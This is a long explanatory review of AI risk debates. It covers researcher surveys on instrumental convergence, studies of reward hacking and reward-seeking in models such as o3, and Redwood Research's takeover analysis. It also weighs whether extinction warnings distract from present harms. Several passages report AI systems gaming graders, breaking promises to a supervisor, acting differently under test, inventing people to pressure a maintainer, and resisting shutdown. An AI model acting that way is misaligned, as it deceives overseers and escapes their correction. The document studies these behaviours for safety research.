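|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (giving AI the goals people would have if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

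The survey's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share of people who had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure counts only those who knew it fairly well or well. About 16% more knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it, along with an unknown number of the remaining 63%.

Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from ordinary machine learning. For example, 41% had either never heard of Markov random fields (a statistical method) or knew only the name.

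### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field also asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, adapted from objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The answers formed two clusters. In the view Field calls "AI as controllable tool", future AI will have no goals of its own, people can always switch it off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who leaned towards the tool view tended to know fewer safety terms and to want artificial general intelligence sooner.

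These clusters group statements rather than respondents. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. Many respondents held parts of both views. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The averages for each profession show where the disagreement lies. A score of 1 means strong disagreement and 5 means strong agreement.

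| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The professions in this sample nearly agreed about self-preservation drives, the belief closest to instrumental convergence, with academics almost as likely as safety researchers to expect an AI to try to survive. The professions disagreed much more about whether today's methods could lead to general intelligence and whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI. Academics were much more likely than safety researchers to think that people could switch it off.

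The averages in the safety researchers' column are weak evidence, though. Each is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven researchers answered these questions. The statement about drives is also broader than instrumental convergence, because it covers an AI that wants to survive for its own sake.

### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

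Other comparisons depend on very few people. Among those who knew instrumental convergence well, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 23 people knew the term well, so the gap amounts to about three people. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, where 15% of those who knew the term well thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Some of that gap comes from the safety researchers, who averaged 1.29 on the off-switch question, so very probably none of them agreed.

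Concern may also lead to knowledge rather than the other way round. Someone who fears that AI will escape control has a reason to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had joined a fellowship on the subject.

Field tried to directly test the effect of reading by giving each respondent one of four short passages at random. One was by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, and another was a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A third was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about technology in general. The fourth, a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither general intelligence nor extinction and served as a baseline. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance.

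This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply need better information. Only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 for each passage, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Reading an extract for five minutes is also a poor substitute for knowing a body of research.

Respondents could also know the idea without knowing the term. Some 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so at least 14% expected them despite knowing the term by name at most. Some sceptics also gave reasons that more reading about alignment wouldn't necessarily remove. One thought neural networks could never produce general intelligence, and another objected to forecasts that simply extend past trends. Rapid progress since the survey is a better answer to these two than an explanation of instrumental convergence would be.

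The survey also indicates that the theory isn't necessary for concern. 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 51% expected self-preservation drives, so at least 26% favoured concern without expecting the drives, presumably because they had other dangers in mind.

### Reasons that don't need the theory

One such danger is a badly specified reward. Developers often train AI by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high score, called the reward. Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), compare the danger to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. An AI system can similarly earn a high score by doing something its designers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

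*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes four training games with hidden loopholes, including one that let a language model tamper with its own reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. A model can do this without any plan to survive or gain resources, and the damage depends on what people have trusted it to do.

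Training can also go wrong when the reward is right. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained agents in more than 100 ways and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments to look for patterns in such mistakes. They found that the most noticeable features of the training environments strongly influenced what the agents pursued elsewhere.

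A program meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays made a similar error when it learned to recognise the hospital each image came from instead of the signs of the disease. It did not represent the possibility of being switched off, so instrumental convergence did not apply to it, but it could still have harmed patients. Present-harms researchers would recognise the problem from Epic's sepsis tool, which used doctors' prescriptions as a sign of sepsis.

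Preventing misuse and making products more reliable are further reasons to do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to fix ten faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Making models resist jailbreaks helps prevent criminal misuse, and reducing sycophancy makes a chatbot's advice more reliable. People can value both without holding any view about what a superintelligent agent would want.

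Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tested it for about half an hour at a time. The agents' best methods worked better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these faults because public tests can measure them. If AI can do much of this work, human alignment researchers will have more reason to study failures that no test measures, such as a model that behaves well only while people are watching.

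### Learning to please the grader

Paul Christiano's recent warnings start from the way developers train AI. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

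Christiano worries that training rewards a system for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that more capable systems learn to exploit the grading. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said models can already detect when they are being tested and adjust their behavior to what the evaluator appears to want. As an example of where this can lead, he cited the Claude agent in AISI's hacking tests that invented several people to pressure a software maintainer.

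A model that exploits one loophole may have learned only that trick, whereas a reward-seeker works out what its grader will reward and acts on it, even where its developers or users want something else. The two are hard to tell apart, and a reward-seeker also looks just like a well-aligned model whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

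The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described company leaders who preferred honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

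| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the documents indicated that the company's leaders wanted the task finished. When the grader wanted the task finished and the leaders wanted honesty, it usually broke its promise. A desire to please the company can't explain this result, because the company and the grader wanted opposite things in both cases.

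Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users and company leaders, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, a user asked for an odd number, and the model disregarded the request because attached data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers.

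The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or company leaders, and it picked out the right one each time. But safety training might have weakened the tendency in the version of o3 that the public used, and the tests covered only coding tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody noticed.

Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seekers, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji, a student on an AI safety course, tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear, though one attempt on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result.

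Researchers want to know which kinds of training lead models to pursue instrumental goals. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits spread during reinforcement learning. They report that it held up in tests on different models and training set-ups.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a company trains a model with 1,000 practice runs. If it spreads them evenly over 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind is useful in 100 runs. If it spreads them over 500 kinds, such a habit is useful in only two runs, while working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 1,000. One comment on *Physics of RL* adds that this depends on what a model learns in one environment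 carrying over to others. Developers could avoid varied training to prevent reward-seeking, but their models would then be less widely useful.

### Why a reward-seeker might want power

Reward-seeking does not depend on instrumental convergence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as a simple goal that fits training well and needs no elaborate reasoning about means and ends. But instrumental convergence matters when researchers ask what a much more capable reward-seeker would do.

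Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares reward-seekers and similar systems with a "classic schemer", an AI whose goal requires control of the whole world's resources. A reward-seeker is safer in several ways. It may care only about its score on the current task, which leaves little time to take over anything. Copies of it don't share a goal, and one would report another if that earned it a reward. Satisfying it also takes almost no resources, since a high score is only a number. Redwood Research suggests offering such systems most of what they want in return for cooperation.

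Several of the dangers that remain don't require the system to seek power. Companies hope to use AI for safety research, which is hard to check, and a reward-seeker would put its effort into whatever its graders could see. Redwood Research calls the result "Potemkin work", because the research might look sound but be worthless. A criminal or another AI could also manipulate a reward-seeker by offering it rewards.

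The argument for takeover depends on how much a more capable system would gain from controlling its own reward. People can lower a score, change the grader or end the task. Even if they treat the system generously, it can't be sure they will continue to, so at some point seizing control might become the most reliable way to secure its reward. Bostrom's agent similarly keeps acquiring resources to make sure it has produced exactly 32 paperclips. The same objection applies in both cases, because the system would have to value a little extra certainty enough to risk failing. A system that cares only about a task lasting an hour would also need to take over very quickly or get help from other copies of itself. Redwood Research expects sufficiently capable systems to find a way to cooperate, but says its analysis is speculative.

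Other systems might want reward only as a means. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that pleases its grader to protect another goal, for example because a low score would lead its developers to retrain it. This is the goal preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Their test can't distinguish this model from one that wants reward for its own sake, because both follow the grader during training. They would differ once the grader could no longer affect them, because a model that had only been protecting another goal would then have no reason to behave well.

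Christiano's own account of a takeover also includes an AI that resists correction. In one lecture he described how an AI working against a government could recruit human allies and confuse people about whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. Faulty grading could explain how such an AI got the wrong goals, but we would need something like instrumental convergence to explain why it opposed the people trying to shut it down.

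Better grading may therefore help only temporarily. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

### Two ways of thinking about AI safety

Researchers disagree about convergence partly because they have different ideas of what counts as evidence. In *More Is Different for AI* (January 2022), Steinhardt distinguished an "engineering" from a "philosophy" approach to machine learning safety. Engineers start with existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to get worse. People who take the philosophy approach start with very advanced systems, even ones unlike anything built so far, and use thought experiments to ask what could go wrong.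 Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's theses belong to the philosophy approach.

The contrast between engineers and philosophers doesn't exactly match the division between near-term and long-term concerns. In Steinhardt's example from law, an engineer might ask how to regulate self-driving cars, and a philosopher might ask whether AI judges could undermine democracy. Work on present harms can be philosophical in this sense, and an engineer can study a small fault today because it may become catastrophic later.

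Steinhardt began mostly on the engineering side, though he had more sympathy for the philosophy approach than the typical machine-learning researcher, who he thought had about none. He found that committed engineers considered the philosophy approach confused and ungrounded, while its supporters thought most engineering work did nothing for long-term safety and might even be misguided.

He came to see value in each approach. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a later post in his series, argues that larger systems often acquire new abilities abruptly, so existing systems are an incomplete guide to future ones. For example, researchers had discussed machine learning since the 1950s, but it became the dominant approach to AI only decades later. Such changes are a good reason to think beyond current models, but they don't show that any particular thought experiment is right.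 Steinhardt's evidence for them comes from observing real systems.

Research on reward-seeking has used both theory and experiment. Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and Carlsmith in 2023 described, on largely theoretical grounds, how training could produce a model that cared about its reward rather than its task. Højmark and colleagues then built a test for this tendency and found it in o3, while vigji used the same test on Olmo 3 and didn't find it. The theoretical work helped researchers decide what to look for, but they had to test models to learn which ones had the problem.

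### Who relies on the argument?

Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith base their concern mainly on instrumental convergence. Omohundro and Bostrom wrote before anyone had a capable general-purpose AI to test, so they had to argue from what almost any goal would require. Carlsmith had early language models to consider, but his estimate of the risk still depends on the claim that flawed goals lead to power-seeking. If that claim is wrong, most of their argument that AI could take over fails.

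Christiano, Redwood Research, and Højmark and colleagues treat instrumental convergence as one of several reasons to work on alignment. They begin with faults that researchers have observed in training, and those faults would need fixing even if no AI ever sought power. They need convergence, or something like it, to explain how a system that cheats on tests could become one that people can't correct.

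Work on sycophancy, jailbreaks or misread X-rays doesn't need the theory of instrumental convergence, though the theory may still motivate some of the people doing it. One researcher may study sycophancy because customers complain about it, while a colleague studies it as practice for controlling a superintelligence.

Field's survey can't show how many alignment researchers belong to each group. The seven safety researchers who answered agreed more strongly that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (average 4.71) than that self-preservation drives would emerge (average 3.71). Some may have disliked the word "spontaneously" in the statement about drives, since instrumental convergence concerns what an agent reasons its way to. But if they took the statement as Field intended, these full-time safety researchers were surer of the danger than of the best-known explanation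 for it.

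## Does attention to one kind of risk come at the expense of the other?

People who make the distraction claim rarely say whose attention they mean. A reader who learns about extinction might worry less about deepfakes. An editor might drop a story on biased software to make room for one on rogue AI, a foundation might move its grants, or a parliament might shelve a bill. Any of these could happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

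Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the claim from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it detracts from dealing with present harms.

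Critics most often skip the question about causes. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, just as warnings of extinction became news. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply, because it attracted investors, whose money then gave people more to worry about. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but the three questions are useful regardless of who asks them. The tests below apply them to individuals, the media, funding and law.

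| Version of the claim | What its supporters need to show |
|---|---|
| Individual concern | People who read about extinction worry less about present harms than they otherwise would |
| Media attention | Stories about extinction replace stories about present harms, rather than stories about something else |
| Money and talent | Donors or researchers who would have worked on present harms choose superintelligence instead |
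| Law | Governments drop or weaken measures against present harms because of warnings about extinction |

### Five headlines and 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the first version in three survey experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited new participants for each experiment: 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

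One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about its immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in subject but not in tone. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

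The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines affected ratings of present harms less consistently.

| Rating of present harms | Change when first measured | Change in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
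| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 is clearly more than chance once we allow for the number of tests, and it goes against the distraction claim. The drop of 0.42 fits the claim but narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with a larger sample. The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its results, which show no consistent distraction but don't rule out a small one. In the third study, people in every group thought AI more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and thought the present harms more likely.

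Reading five headlines once is a weak substitute for years of news coverage. Rating scales also let participants give every danger a nine out of ten, whereas an editor has one front page and a minister has limited staff. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said cautiously that discussing long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. But a senator who is alert to both kinds of risk may still only have time to work on one bill.

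### What the news covers

Existential risk takes up a small part of AI news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news articles from around the world by the kind of risk they reported, and found that 50.6% covered societal risks and 7.2% covered existential risks. In the United States, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that 21.6% of articles from left-leaning outlets and 20.8% from right-leaning outlets covered the risk of misinformation.

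Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) have a different impression. They write in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that much of the mainstream English-language press amplified the story of catastrophe throughout 2023. Both accounts could be right, since a subject can dominate the front pages for a few months and still make up a small share of all articles. Neither shows whether stories about extinction replaced stories about present harms. To find out, researchers would have to track coverage in the same outlets from before the 2023 warnings until well after them.

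Google searches are a rough measure of public attention. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who compared searches before and after warnings of extinction from AI became prominent that spring. Searches for algorithmic bias, and for most of the AI ethics researchers and organisations on Grunewald's list, held steady or grew. Grunewald also tried to estimate how interest in existential risk affected such searches, separately from interest in AI generally. Most of the estimated effects were close to zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to reduce searches about copyright somewhat and to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. These estimates assume that nothing else influenced both searches about existential risk and searches about the other topics, which Grunewald admitted was unrealistic.

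### Money and researchers

Grunewald also looked at grants. In August 2023, after the warnings, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years. The foundation's previous grant to DAIR, in 2021, was $1 million over three years. The Algorithmic Justice League also received more per year than before. But foundations often take many months to decide on a grant, so it was too early to conclude that the change of mood had left funders' priorities unchanged.

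Later commitments make a collapse in funding for present harms look unlikely. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) described its aim as reducing wealthy developers' control over AI. The MacArthur Foundation lists the programme's priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security. Not all of the money will pay for research on harms, since the programme also supports artists and schools.

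The other side has more money. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. Its public grants in the area came to roughly $400 million in 2025, about four times what Humanity AI's ten foundations together plan to spend in an average year. Coefficient Giving still calls efforts to reduce the risks from advanced AI "profoundly underfunded", in an article where it invites other donors to join it.

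Present-harms researchers can fairly feel outspent given this gap, but it doesn't show that they lost funding to superintelligence research. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, support about a dozen causes. If they stopped paying for alignment research, they might well move the money to global health, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to go to DAIR. The claim that one field takes money from the other would be much stronger if its supporters could name foundations that moved their funding from bias or surveillance to superintelligence.

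It is harder to measure whether concern about superintelligence draws researchers away from near-term harms. Price cites a *Washington Post* article about Stanford and other elite universities, in which critics complained that people worried about AI were obsessed with "one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field's early members to transhumanism, online groups devoted to rationality, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Few of these people would probably have studied tenant-screening software if they had never heard of superintelligence. It is less clear what a machine-learning student today would do, since they could work on either problem and can find more grants for one of them. It would help to survey new alignment researchers about what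 they would otherwise have done, though people are not very good at answering such questions.

### What legislators have passed

Warnings about extinction do not appear to have pushed present harms out of American federal law. Congress has legislated on deepfakes and largely neglected superintelligence. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, according to a tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2025). The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

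Congress has passed no comparable law on the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals pending on 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast they increase their models' capabilities.

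| Where | Deepfakes | The most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | TAKE IT DOWN Act in force; bills on AI impersonation pending | Three main bills pending, none passed |
| US states | Four ban certain deepfakes in political advertisements; 27 more require disclosure | A few laws, such as California's 2025 transparency law |
| European Union | AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with some exceptions | AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks |

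The EU's AI Act shows that one law can deal with both kinds of risk. It began as a law about particular uses of AI. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU "scrambled to modify" it once generative models appeared. Legislators added duties for the developers of powerful models and kept the separate rule on deepfakes.

Legislative time is still scarce. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them would impose transparency, incident reporting and outside audits on developers of advanced AI. Bills on present harms are waiting too. A later tracker by Steptoe (2026) lists a bill that would ban using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud, and by August that bill had not moved past introduction. With so many bills waiting, one about superintelligence could delay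 one about fraud, or the reverse, but so far neither kind has advanced much.

A more direct conflict arose over a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would make large developers publish plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models, and in return would stop states from enforcing certain AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal proposal yet on the safety of such models, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode too much state law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the ban as lasting three years and focusing on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models. Many state laws against political deepfakes would probably survive such a ban, though much would depend on how courts read it.

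This gave groups focused on superintelligence risk a chance to accept weaker protection from present harms in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk, and at least one prominent group refused. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the ban, telling ArcaMax that existing state laws did far more to protect children and consumers. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate to set binding standards for advanced AI and let states keep the right to go further. None of the three bills pending in December would override stronger state laws.

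Even so, the letter had to set priorities. Its minimum demands were about advanced AI, and it listed further rules on children's use of chatbots among the other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". This is a mild form of the trade-off critics fear, although organisations that campaign for children also signed the letter.

### Britain narrows an institute's remit

The most plausible case of displacement comes from the UK. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that the new AI Safety Institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, the AISI discussed in earlier sections. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias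 or freedom of speech" and will instead concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

The institute lost its role in studying bias, at least on paper, but it is less certain how much work stopped. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute had never done much about bias, and the government mostly withdrew a promise rather than ending existing work. Kyle (2025) told the chair of Parliament's science committee that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, citing the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination. Supporting such projects is no substitute for a permanent team of scientists with access to leading companies' models. Michael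 Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among the specialists who objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

However, fear of extinction doesn't explain the change well. The institute gained a new team to work on fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms. The government chose crime and national security over fairness, which is different from choosing future risks over present ones. The politics of that week also suggest another explanation. The announcement came just after a summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance had warned against too much caution about AI, and Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle sounded similar when he spoke of helping "to unleash AI and grow the economy".

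The House of Lords had earlier warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from immediate problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that these problems included cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. Most of them would fit within the renamed institute's remit. Bias was not listed, so a government could heed the Lords' warning and still leave out the people whom biased software harms.

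The critics do have one strong point, which is that the definition of "safety" affects which risks get attention. Kyle's letter kept risks "from the models themselves" within the institute's concerns, so when the government cut the list of problems, it kept loss of control but dropped bias. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains that if "safety" means only preventing future catastrophes, governments will consult experts on catastrophe, and companies can talk about safety while resisting rules on what they sell now.

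### Harms missing from the agenda

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues see the same problem in international politics. They reviewed 167 papers on foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products, and identified 14 categories of risks and harms to individuals, society and the living world. The papers covered discrimination, privacy, exploited labour and the use of natural resources. The UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, by contrast, gave priority to speculative catastrophes. The reviewers call this difference a "visibility gap".

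Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally deals with global threats, much as climate summits deal with warming more than with local air pollution. The comparison works for a biased hospital algorithm, which a national regulator can inspect. It works less well for mining materials for chips, or for the people in poorer countries who filter disturbing content for companies in richer ones, because these problems cross borders and one government can't do much about them alone.

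It is also hard to know what the summit would have discussed without the fear of extinction, or whether it would have taken place at all. By contrast, Campos and Schiff write that national governments' documents on AI overwhelmingly include large sections on ethics, and they describe AI ethics as unusually successful at getting policymakers' attention.

Later international meetings are better evidence than the 2023 agenda. According to CSIS, they turned away from safety towards sovereignty, investment and the adoption of AI. If existential risk had been keeping exploited workers and polluted land off the agenda, those issues should have received more attention as it declined, but the attention went to investment instead. People who worry about either kind of harm seem to have lost more attention to economic ambition than to each other.

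Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two researchers who helped write the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures, reject the idea that the two kinds of risk compete for attention. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they argue that present harms and the risk of extinction share root causes. The first is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. One American health system, for example, used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, its software underestimated how ill they were. The second cause is competition without accountability, which encourages organisations to deploy AI before checking it. The Dutch tax authority, for instance, replaced human judgement with risk profiles in the name of efficiency, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

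Brauner and Chan propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and research on social effects. Of these, audits best serve both groups. Oversight of computing power does so less well, because a government that watches for very large training runs may catch a dangerous new model, but the Dutch risk profiles needed far less computing power. Auditors also have limited time, which has to be split between systems like welfare software and the latest model from OpenAI. Brauner and Chan concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. A common cause makes cooperation easier, but someone still has to decide how to divide the budget.

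### Can present harms crowd out preparation for catastrophe?

Critics have focused almost entirely on whether concern about catastrophe distracts from near-term harms. Because attention is limited, concern about near-term harms can just as easily distract from catastrophe, and a reader who followed the advice of the *Nature* editorial that Price criticised would be neglecting catastrophe on purpose.

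There is less evidence about the reverse claim, that attention to immediate risks makes people worry less about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about immediate risks, so their experiments could in principle detect this effect, but their analysis concentrates on the original distraction claim.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as proof that talk of extinction hadn't taken over legislators' attention. It could equally be an example of the reverse problem, in which concern about a wider set of harms becomes an argument against a law on the most extreme ones. One of Newsom's objections was that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might prove just as disruptive. He also worried that the bill would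 harm the state's AI companies, so we can't tell how much the objection about smaller models mattered. A year later he signed a narrower law on advanced models.

Campaigners could also draw attention away from extinction risk by accident. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This may well attract more supporters, but people who join because they fear for their jobs will want laws about jobs, and a politician could satisfy them without doing anything about an AI that resists shutdown.

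Superintelligence-risk researchers have some reason to accept that bargain. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens don't trust its elections or its courts would find it hard to agree on a pause. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

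Delay is a bigger problem for preparation if the forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 are right. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. A law meant to keep people in control of superintelligence has to be in force before they lose that control, whereas a late law against deepfake fraud can still protect later victims.

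## How far apart are the two research communities, and what problems do they share?

Researchers who study present harms and those who study superintelligence risk have argued mostly in open letters, newspapers and interviews, where a few well-known people speak for everyone else. Research papers better show how the rest of the two fields behave. Two teams have studied who writes papers with whom and how often papers in one field discuss the other. They found little cooperation and very little hostility.

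### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard any that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442.

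Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. The two fields were about equally large, with 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers, and only 609 papers were mixed. Authors got their labels the same way, from all their papers together.

Roytburg and Miller's main result concerns homophily, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves. Among authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The rate was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Those two rates imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each one between the fields. Together, that makes 4.9 of every 5.9 collaborations, or 83.1%, so the overall figure cannot include collaborations with mixed authors.

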